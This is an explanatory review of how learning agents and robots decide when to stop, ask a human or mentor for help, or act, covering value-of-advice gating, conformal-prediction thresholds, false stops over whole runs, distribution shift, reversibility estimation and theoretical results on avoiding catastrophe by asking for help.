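A real agent has to estimate the value of an answer before it knows the answer. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, built a gate that does this for an agent that can ask a language model for advice. The gate predicts the possible replies, works out what the agent would do after each, and averages the resulting values. It then subtracts the value of not asking, which leaves an estimate $\hat{\Delta}$, and the agent asks only if

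$$\hat{\Delta} - \beta \geq c$$

where $\beta$ is a margin for error in the estimate and $c$ the cost of asking. They point out that even in a familiar state, a small doubt can matter if it changes which action is best.

In a simulated grid world where the agent had to go to a named object, the gate improved the agent's return by about 0.03 over never asking, with either of two advisors. The agent asked 75 to 82 times over 60 episodes. An agent that always asked did so about 3,400 times and did worse than one that never asked, because the advisor's mistakes overrode a policy that was improving. A gate that used only uncertainty also did worse than never asking. Its score exceeded the threshold in almost every state the agent visited.

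The result is weaker support for judging the value of each question than it first appears. When Shihab and colleagues gave other gates the same number of questions, theirs beat random timing only with the smaller advisor, and it never beat a schedule that asked the questions early in each episode. The benefit came mostly from asking rarely. On a second task, where advice did not help, the agent still asked about 60 times. The method was also sensitive to the margin $\beta$. The version with a formal guarantee needed a margin of about 2.14, more than any answer could be worth, so the agent never asked.

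### A percentile of ordinary scores

Many designers have no estimate of the penalties for harm and unnecessary stops, so they set the threshold from validation data. They run the agent in ordinary conditions and choose, say, the 99th percentile of its uncertainty scores, so that about 1 per cent of ordinary observations trigger a stop. This method requires no examples of harm, but it fixes only the rate of false stops, not the share of hazards caught. The threshold is the same whether the penalty for harm is 5 or 100.

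Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, based the threshold on an average instead of a percentile. Their agent must cross a simulated frozen lake without falling into holes. A fast policy, trained on 100 maps, chooses each move while a small language model works on a plan in the background. The agent measures the policy's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The mean uncertainty on separate validation maps was about 0.09, and the researchers set the threshold just above it, at 0.1, so that crossing it would indicate an unfamiliar observation.

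How often ordinary observations exceed 0.1 depends on the spread of their scores as well as the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, about 2 per cent would exceed it, compared with 42 per cent if the standard deviation were 0.05. The validation maps were also new to the policy, so the average score on them already reflected some unfamiliarity.

When the score exceeds 0.1, the agent waits for a plan that has passed a check in simulation. If none arrives before a time limit, the fast policy takes over again, even though the scene has not changed. The time limit prevents an endless wait, but the policy then makes the same move that the high score had flagged.

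| Map | Reward, fast policy alone | Reward, full system | Moves from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 27.9% |
| 6 × 6, slippery | 0.64 | 0.93 | 58.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 81.2% |

A finished plan takes control even when uncertainty is below the threshold, so the last column does not measure how often uncertainty exceeded it. The system clearly helped, but much of the gain may come from the plans. Another method also consulted the language model when uncertainty was high but took its advice one move at a time, and it did no better than the fast policy alone on the two harder maps. Gavenski and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.1 on all three maps, so the results do not show whether 0.05 or 0.2 would have worked better.

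### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate, provided new cases resemble the ones used to set it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced it to robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth option, E, for a step not on the list.
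2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the correct letter in $N$ example scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct letter.
4. The designer picks a tolerated failure rate $\epsilon$ and sorts the scores from low to high. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score at rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$.
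5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If exactly one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose there are 19 scenarios, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the 18th lowest score is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, both options remain and the robot asks. If there is only a plastic bowl and it gets 0.85, the robot goes ahead.

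The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all of them are sorted together. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being at or below the threshold, which means that the correct option is in the set:

$$P\left(y \in C(x)\right) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of options that the robot keeps in scenario $x$ and $y$ is the correct one. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can do worse. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a slightly stricter threshold, which made the guarantee hold with 99 per cent probability for the set they had drawn.

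The model's probabilities need not be accurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the method still reached its target of 85 per cent correct plans. However, the robot would have asked questions in 86 per cent of scenarios instead of 67 per cent.

The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes everything relevant, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. In a kitchen test with a real robot, 87 per cent of plans were correct but only 76 per cent of tasks succeeded.

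Two further limits matter for safety. First, the failure rate covers all scenarios, including those where the robot asks for help. If it asks in 67 per cent of scenarios and the tolerated rate is 15 per cent, the failures could all occur in the 33 per cent where it acts alone, making 45 per cent of its unassisted actions wrong. Second, all failures count equally towards the 15 per cent, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Conformal prediction turns a tolerated failure rate into a threshold, but the designer still has to set that rate by weighing the consequences.

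### False stops over a whole run

An agent that makes many decisions in a row needs a much lower false-stop rate for each one. If a gate wrongly stops 1 per cent of steps and the errors are independent, the share of 100-step runs with at least one false stop is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

This is the same calculation as for many irrelevant features, with steps in place of features. A robot that takes ten steps a second finishes a 100-step run in ten seconds. To wrongly interrupt only 1 per cent of such runs, the gate could wrongly stop at only one step in 10,000.

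Errors in real runs tend to cluster, because a shadow that confuses the robot now will probably still confuse it a tenth of a second later. At the same error rate per step, clustering leaves more runs uninterrupted and interrupts the rest repeatedly. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) measured how often a robot in a toy kitchen asked for help. With a conformal threshold on entropy, the robot asked at 3.1 per cent of steps in successful runs, or about once every two runs. With a classifier trained on step-by-step labels, it asked at 4.7 per cent of steps in successful runs. In failed runs, it asked at 47 per cent of steps with the classifier and 12 per cent with the entropy threshold.

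A designer can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot. The monitor smooths the score over time, takes the highest value in each normal run, and sets the threshold at a percentile of those maxima. A limit of 1 per cent then applies to runs instead of steps. The rank rule requires at least 99 normal runs for such a limit.

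Ren and colleagues also calibrated on whole sequences, but their reason was that the robot's first action affects what it sees next, so the steps of one task are not independent examples. They treated each task as a single example and scored it by the step where the model gave the correct option its lowest probability. In 50 trials of sorting three toy foods, the robot succeeded in 74 per cent, against a target success rate of 75 per cent. Without help it succeeded in only 38 per cent. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps but in 92 per cent of trials. Many of those questions were necessary, because the instructions left out some of the person's preferences by design. Even so, someone who heard only the rate per step would underestimate how often they had to be available.

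### Later methods

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose from descriptions of those outcomes and "none of the above". A set containing only "none" means the robot can't do the task and needs a person to take control.

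With a target of 85 per cent, people intervened in 5 to 6 per cent of the robot's steps across one simulated and two real tasks. A gate based on disagreement within an ensemble of policies required intervention in 16 to 27 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that policies can disagree about a movement even when all the movements they propose would work. They count a spoken question as a single step, because answering one takes less effort than steering the robot.

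Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, test each candidate threshold by running the robot with it. This is necessary because a stop changes everything that follows, so recordings made with one threshold do not show what would happen with another. If $F$ of $N$ runs fail, they calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$:

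$$p = P\left(\text{Binomial}(N, \epsilon) \leq F\right)$$

They accept a threshold if $p$ is small enough, then choose the accepted threshold with the fewest requests for help. Testing many thresholds makes a bad one more likely to pass by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 20 per cent, a threshold needs 14 runs without a failure if it is the only one tested, and 24 if it is one of ten.

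This procedure works with any signal, so Liu and colleagues could compare several under the same rules. The figures are averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Signal for asking | Tasks completed | Steps where the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 0% |
| Random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Visual distance from stored examples | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Entropy of the proposed actions | 70.2% | 59.1% |
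| Predicted error of the proposed action | 72.0% | 49.0% |

A robot that used visual distance, a novelty score, to decide when to ask an expert for help asked more often and completed fewer tasks than one that predicted its own error. Careful calibration did not make up for measuring novelty instead of error. Even the best version asked at about half of all steps, and the expert was another trained policy, so the experiment did not test whether a person would tire of the questions.

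Most of these methods limit false stops or overall failures. To limit missed hazards directly, the designer has to calibrate on harmful cases alone. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for a system that rewords a robot's instructions, where a rewording is harmful if it makes success less likely. The system rewords an instruction only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold, which is set at a high percentile of the scores of harmful examples. If there are too few examples to calculate that percentile, the threshold is infinite and the system never rewords anything. Letting through at most 5 per cent of harmful cases requires at least 19 harmful examples, and a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99. A designer who has no examples of harm therefore cannot use this method to decide when to let a robot move.

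### When deployment differs from calibration

The rank argument fails if new cases come from a different source, because their scores are no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models predicted kidney disease, with prediction sets that should have contained the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Four met the target on patients from the original data, but on a different group of patients the sets contained the right answer only 21 to 25 per cent of the time.

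The loss is often more gradual. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets with increasing amounts of change. Conformal methods were close to their target on unchanged data, fell short under mild changes, and fell far short under severe ones. No method that always gave an answer met its target under the most severe changes.

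A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) limits the damage. If the new distribution is within $\rho$ of the old one, a guarantee of $1 - \alpha$ falls to no less than

$$1 - \alpha - \rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A 90 per cent guarantee with $\rho = 0.05$ becomes 85 per cent. The bound can be useless for camera images. If no calibration image had a black ceiling and every new one does, $\rho$ is 1 and the guarantee falls to zero, even if the robot predicts collisions as well as before. Since the conformal threshold uses only the scores, the designer can compare the distributions of scores instead of images. The full guarantee still holds if the black ceiling doesn't change the distribution of scores.

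The agent itself can change too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that storing a language model's weights at lower precision after calibration, or changing how randomly it picks words, could make its prediction sets contain the right answer much less often than intended, even though the questions were the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* notes that robots also wear out and their sensors drift. Liu and colleagues draw a new set of calibration runs each time their robot adds examples to its memory, and Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after retraining the policy.

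*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states that its limit on false alarms holds only when new runs come from the same distribution as the normal runs used for calibration. The limit therefore covers false alarms in the familiar corridor, where an alarm meant to detect the unfamiliar is least needed, but not those set off by a harmless new ceiling. It also does not limit how many new hazards the alarm will miss.

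### A test plan

A designer can measure what the guarantee leaves out by testing the gate on four kinds of situation.

| Situation | Example | Correct response | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | Clear corridor, white ceiling | Carry on | The threshold is too strict |
| Harmless novelty | Clear corridor, black ceiling | Carry on | Irrelevant features trigger the alarm |
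| Harmful novelty | First traffic cone | Stop | The models agree and are wrong |
| Familiar hazard | A bin like those in training | Stop | The signal tracks novelty instead of danger |

The results for each row need to stay separate, because a gate that stops for everything new and nothing familiar would score 100 per cent on a test with only the first and third rows, and 0 per cent on the other two. Neither Mohammedalamen and colleagues' image tests nor Seo and colleagues' Jenga replays included anything new but harmless.

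Standard benchmarks rarely test whether an agent stops at the right moment. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robots. Only five explicitly tested whether an agent could anticipate the effects of its actions, and only three whether it could verify the outcome. An agent can complete a task without doing either well, so a high success rate is not evidence that it would stop when it should.

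To count false stops, the tester has to find out what the blocked action would have done. One way is to repeat each scene with the gate switched off, in simulation or with soft obstacles. The tester can then count unnecessary requests for help separately from failed actions, as Yuan and colleagues do.

A single threshold gives only one combination of false stops and missed hazards, so the tester should vary it and plot the curve. In this invented example, autonomy is the share of harmless scenes in which the robot carries on. Hazards make up 2 per cent of scenes, and a false stop carries a penalty of 0.5. The last two columns give the average penalty per scene from false stops and missed hazards combined.

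| Autonomy | Hazards missed | Cost if harm costs 100 | Cost if harm costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 8% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 60% | 1.20 | 0.06 |

The best setting is 70 per cent autonomy if the penalty for harm is 100, and 99 per cent if it is 5. The curve shows how many hazards the gate misses at each level of autonomy, and the penalties determine which point on it is best. Curves also allow a fair comparison of two gates, because a gate that stops more often will usually miss fewer hazards regardless of its quality. A gate that misses fewer hazards at every level of autonomy is better whatever the penalties.

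The tester should choose the threshold on one set of buildings and test it on another. Two images taken a second apart in the same corridor are nearly identical, so a random split of images would put near-duplicates in both sets and make the gate look better than it is.

### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose the gate misses nothing in $n$ independent trials. The true miss rate could still be above zero, and the largest rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

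$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

so $p$ is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a miss, the upper bound is 3 per cent. This is Liu and colleagues' test with $F = 0$ and a single threshold.

By this rule, strict thresholds take many trials to check. In the example where harm counts as a loss of 100, the agent should act without looking only if the chance of harm is below about 0.5 per cent. Showing that a type of action meets this threshold takes about 600 trials without harm. A threshold of one in 10,000 would take 30,000.

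The trials also have to be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the robot will work. Six hundred approaches to one cone in one corridor mostly repeat a single trial and provide little evidence about a cone lying on its side or a glass door. If the test includes one miss, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so a tester who fixes the fault and discards the failed trial would overstate how safe the gate is.

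## Looking, retreating or asking after a stop

When a gate blocks an action, the agent must choose what to do instead, and detecting that the situation has changed may not be enough to make that choice. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) reports that for one kind of change to a simulated walking robot, a trained component picked the better of two behaviours 78 per cent of the time, but this did not improve the robot's control.

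An agent that has stopped can wait, look, retreat or ask a mentor. Each response rests on a different assumption.

| Response | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The situation stays safe while the agent does nothing | A car stopped in a junction blocks a fire engine |
| Look | Some sensor or test can settle the question | A car's cameras cannot tell lava from rock |
| Retreat | The agent knows a safe state and can reach it | A rover has driven down a slope it cannot climb |
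| Ask | A competent mentor answers in time | More cars ask for help than the dispatchers can answer |

The lava example comes from *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025). Driving closer does not help the car tell lava from rock, because both produce the same readings at any distance.

Wray and colleagues compare existing methods by whether they work when a single failure can destroy the agent, when changes can't be undone and when time is short. A drone that flies back to base after any unfamiliar event abandons its mission and learns nothing that would help next time. An agent that heads for familiar states has to be able to reach them, and one that replans at length may find a good answer too late. Some robots replan until a time limit and then fall back on a default. Wray and colleagues think this comes close to what is needed,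 but the designer sets the limit in advance, so it is the same whether the robot has ten seconds or ten minutes. They suggest, but have not built, an agent that first judges how urgent the situation is and how much control it has, as people seem to do, and then chooses its response.

### When stopping is the danger

Suppose a self-driving car is halfway over a railway crossing when it detects an unfamiliar object, a strip of silver foil, on the road ahead. The figures in this example are invented.

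| Action | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on over the foil | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Reverse towards the car behind | 3% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Wait a minute for an answer | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

The car should drive on, because the loss would be only 10 even if the foil were certain to damage it. A gate designed as if waiting were safe would choose the worst of the three actions, so the gate has to estimate the risk of the fallback action as well as the proposed one.

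Waiting can also eliminate other options. Suppose a delivery drone has four minutes of battery left and is three minutes from base. If it hovers for the 90 seconds an operator takes to answer, it can no longer get home. If it heads for base as soon as it asks, the answer will probably come too late to save the delivery, but the drone will land safely.

### Learning what can be undone

A retreat is possible only if the agent can still get back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) call a state irreversible if a robot can't return from it to its starting conditions without help, as when an arm has pushed a peg off the table. They trained simulated robots with a method called PAINT, in which a classifier estimates whether the current state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot asks a person to reset the scene. The robot also learns to avoid irreversible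 states, because its training treats entering one as worse than anything that can happen in the task itself.

The classifier needs labels, which the person provides at each reset. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. For a recording of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 labels.

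PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to place a mug on a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or about one for every 25,000 steps. An earlier method, which estimated reversibility without human labels from the order in which states usually occur, needed many more. In a maze, PAINT's classifier wrongly marked everything off the route to the goal as irreversible. The error helped by keeping the agent on the route, but it would cause false stops if the goal moved.

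PAINT asks for help only once the robot seems to be stuck, so a person doesn't have to watch constantly, but it does not prevent the mistake. A limit of 0.5 gives equal weight to needless requests and missed ones. Xie and colleagues note that the classifier can misjudge irreversible states that the robot first meets late in training, which delays the request. They did not test PAINT on real robots.

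More recent methods judge an action instead of the state the agent is already in. The "Reversibility Shield" in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) estimates the chance of getting back to the starting states if a recovery policy takes over after action $a$:

$$Q_{\text{rev}}(s,a) = p_{\text{back}} + \gamma\, p_{\text{free}}\, \bar{Q}$$

Here $p_{\text{back}}$ is the chance that the action leads straight to a starting state, and $p_{\text{free}}$ is the chance that it leaves the agent neither back at the start nor trapped. $\bar{Q}$ is the average score of the recovery policy's next action in the latter case. The task policy acts only while the score is at or above a threshold. Because of the discount, a slow return can score the same as an unlikely one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a return that is certain but takes 100 steps scores 0.37, the same as a 37 per cent chance of returning in one step.

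*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility without labels by keeping a running average of how often the agent comes back to a state within $K$ steps of taking an action. This measures how often the agent returns, which can differ from whether it could. A robot that delivers a parcel and carries on to the next address would score its route as irreversible, even though it could turn round.

### Why an agent cannot try everything

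When some mistakes are permanent, an agent can't learn about every action by trying it. A person can put a peg back on the table but can't undo a collision with a pedestrian. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, and that the agent can't predict which.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that persistent exploration can end very badly. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any world that a computer could simulate, its expected return approaches the best available from its current position. Suppose an agent presses a button 1,000 times and then never again. Its experience also fits a world in which the 1,001st press brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent would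 always fall short of the best available return, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep pressing the button, and the same argument applies to any other action available in a situation that keeps recurring.

If one of those behaviours destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most

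$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 5 per cent after 300 attempts, and it keeps falling towards zero. The agent avoids destroying itself only if it loses every opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities.

The proof assumes that the true world does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever. It gives no timescale, so the agent might work for years first. It also applies only to asymptotically optimal agents, a demanding standard. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either nothing forever, or nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action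 once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt would lower its expected value to below 0.46. It therefore stops trying the second action and may never get the higher reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. The mentor need not be an expert at the task, but must be someone who would not cause the harm in question.

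### Acting on the worst plausible world

Mentee maximises its average reward when it acts alone. The agent that Cohen and Hutter describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is more cautious. It ranks its models of the world by how strongly it believes them, takes them from the top until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models:

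$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it has kept and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. Suppose a robot can take its usual route or a new short cut:

| World model | Belief | Value of short cut | Value of usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 25% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
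| C | 4% | 0 | 0.5 |

The remaining 1 per cent covers other models. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the robot only has to consider models A and B, and it takes the short cut because the worst case is 0.7. If $\beta$ is 0.97, it also has to consider model C, so it keeps to the usual route.

An agent this cautious might never learn that the short cut is safe, so it sometimes lets the mentor choose. At each step, it draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its beliefs. It works out what the mentor would earn in that world and defers if this exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. If the robot with $\beta = 0.97$ draws model A and a mentor who takes short cuts, the difference is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. With a margin drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, it has a 20 per cent chance of deferring. It always defers if every option has a worst case of zero, where a planner without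 a mentor would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, too, eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less. They also prove that if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described that event. The proof imagines a world exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, both worlds predict the same observations, so experience can never make the agent doubt the second relative to the first. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to keep this second world in its set, causing the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then either does something else or defers to the mentor. The chance that the protection fails is at most

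$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in the second world. If that belief is one in a million, keeping the bound to 1 per cent requires $\beta = 0.99999999$.

The theorem applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. If neither the robot nor its mentor had driven under a black ceiling before, a sufficiently pessimistic robot would wait for the mentor to do it first. The robot could then follow, so the halt need not be permanent. However, Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, because the calculation is feasible only with very simple sets of models. Their guarantee of good performance also holds only in the limit, so it does not bound how long the robot will take to catch up with its mentor.

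### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid calculating beliefs about whole worlds. In their model, the agent sees an input in each round, such as the scene in front of it, and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does that. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ rounds is therefore the product

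$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

A few risky rounds lower a product much more than they lower an average. If an agent takes a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe in each of 10 rounds out of 10,000 and no risk in the rest, its average payoff is 0.9995, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.1 per cent.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The usual aim in learning theory is for average regret per round to approach zero, which allows any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because in real life it would find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely one had been.

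For an answer to be useful in more than one situation, similar situations must call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume that

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. If the agent in situation $x$ copies what the mentor did in situation $x'$, the added danger is at most $L$ times the distance between them. SafeOpt makes a similar assumption about how quickly safety can change.

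### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although its mentor never would. They divide the possible inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

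Take a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, with $L = 1$ and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. A wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 of them leave a chance of survival of

$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} \approx 0.00001$$

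The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and never guess. With a million, each section is so narrow that the wrong action carries very little risk, and the agent would survive about 88 per cent of the time even if it guessed in every round. The result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance. It describes the worst case, so it does not mean that every robot that rarely asks will fail.

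### A familiarity test that includes the action

The worst case depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no overall pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Suppose every policy in the class is of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than $d$ metres". For any single distance, some values of $d$ make the car brake and others make it drive on, but no value makes it brake at 10 metres and drive on at 5. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and each answer from the mentor rules out many values of $d$ at once. In the sections example, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

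Their algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check on familiarity:

1. The agent gives every candidate policy a weight. In a small, random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of each policy that disagrees.
2. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and the policy proposes an action.
3. The agent looks through its stored answers for the most similar input where the mentor took that same action.
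4. If even that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise, it carries out the proposal.

The test in step 4 is

$$\min_{(x,y)\,:\,y = \pi_t(x_t)} \lVert x_t - x \rVert > \varepsilon^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe an input and $\varepsilon$ sets how strict the test is. Suppose the mentor drove on at 10 metres from an obstacle and braked at 2 metres, the limit is 1.5 metres, and the car is now 3 metres away. If the proposal is to brake, the nearest matching example is 1 metre off, so the car brakes. If the proposal is to drive on, the nearest one is 7 metres off, so the car asks. An ordinary novelty score would be the same for both proposals.

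The algorithm's learning method limits the number of rounds in which the agent's action differs from the mentor's. Its familiarity test limits the danger of each such mistake, because the mentor must have taken the same action in a similar situation. Plaut and colleagues show that the number of mistakes multiplied by the danger of each approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question also approaches zero, because stored answers gradually cover the space of possible inputs. The result requires either inputs that are not too concentrated in a few places or a stricter form of learnability, called finite Littlestone dimension.

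The test still measures distance in all $n$ dimensions. If one of them is the colour of the ceiling, a black ceiling will make the car ask even if the right action is obvious, and every irrelevant dimension adds to the space the answers must cover. But if the designer leaves out a dimension that matters, two situations may look close even though the same action is safe in only one of them.

### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

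The 2024 model covers only whether the agent avoids catastrophe. An agent with a task must also earn reward, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case. Its agent is never reset and may never see exactly the same state twice.

Plaut and colleagues also use a stricter definition of regret than Ma and Lee, whose measure falls to zero once a robot has broken its wheels. They start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the agent gets stuck in one that gives 0, the agent's regret grows by 1 per step.

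They prove that both regret and questions become a vanishing share of the total number of steps. The proof splits the regret in two. One part comes from the agent choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the other from the agent ending up in worse states. The danger in the 2024 model can stand for any difference between where the agent's action leads and where the mentor's would have led. An algorithm that keeps the total of these differences small will probably stay close to the mentor's path. A departure from that path can lose at most 1 per step, so the regret after $T$ steps is at most

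$$(T+1) \times R_{\text{cat}}$$

where $R_{\text{cat}}$ is the total danger that the agent adds over all $T$ steps. If $R_{\text{cat}}$ is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 0.01 per step on average. The learning method in the first part of the algorithm can also be replaced by others that meet the proof's conditions.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle in practice. It grows roughly as a power of $T$ that is close to 1 when inputs have many dimensions. For a million steps, ignoring constants and the other factors in the bounds, the share of steps with a question would be:

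| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs to measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. They suggest that starting the agent with recorded examples could greatly reduce how many questions it asks.

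### Absent, slow, overloaded and mistaken mentors

All these theorems assume that the mentor answers whenever the agent asks, before anything else happens. If nobody is available, the agent needs another fallback action. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent chose low-risk guesses when a signal showed that help was unavailable, but it had learned in training what that signal meant. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as a person does after food poisoning, but their model does not cover this.

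A mentor who answers too slowly can be as little use as no mentor at all. If an operator takes 20 seconds to answer, a car travelling at 15 metres a second has to ask 300 metres before it needs the answer, or find somewhere safe to wait. The agent may also need more than one answer. In *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for learning when to involve an expert, the agent can hand over control and later ask for it back, so it has to decide both when to call the expert and when it no longer needs them.

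Overload can happen even when each agent rarely asks questions. If 1,000 robots each make one decision a second and ask about one decision in 1,000, together they ask 60 questions a minute, and a single event such as the San Francisco power cut can make many of them ask at once. The theorems limit how many questions one agent asks over its whole run, but not how many agents ask at the same moment.

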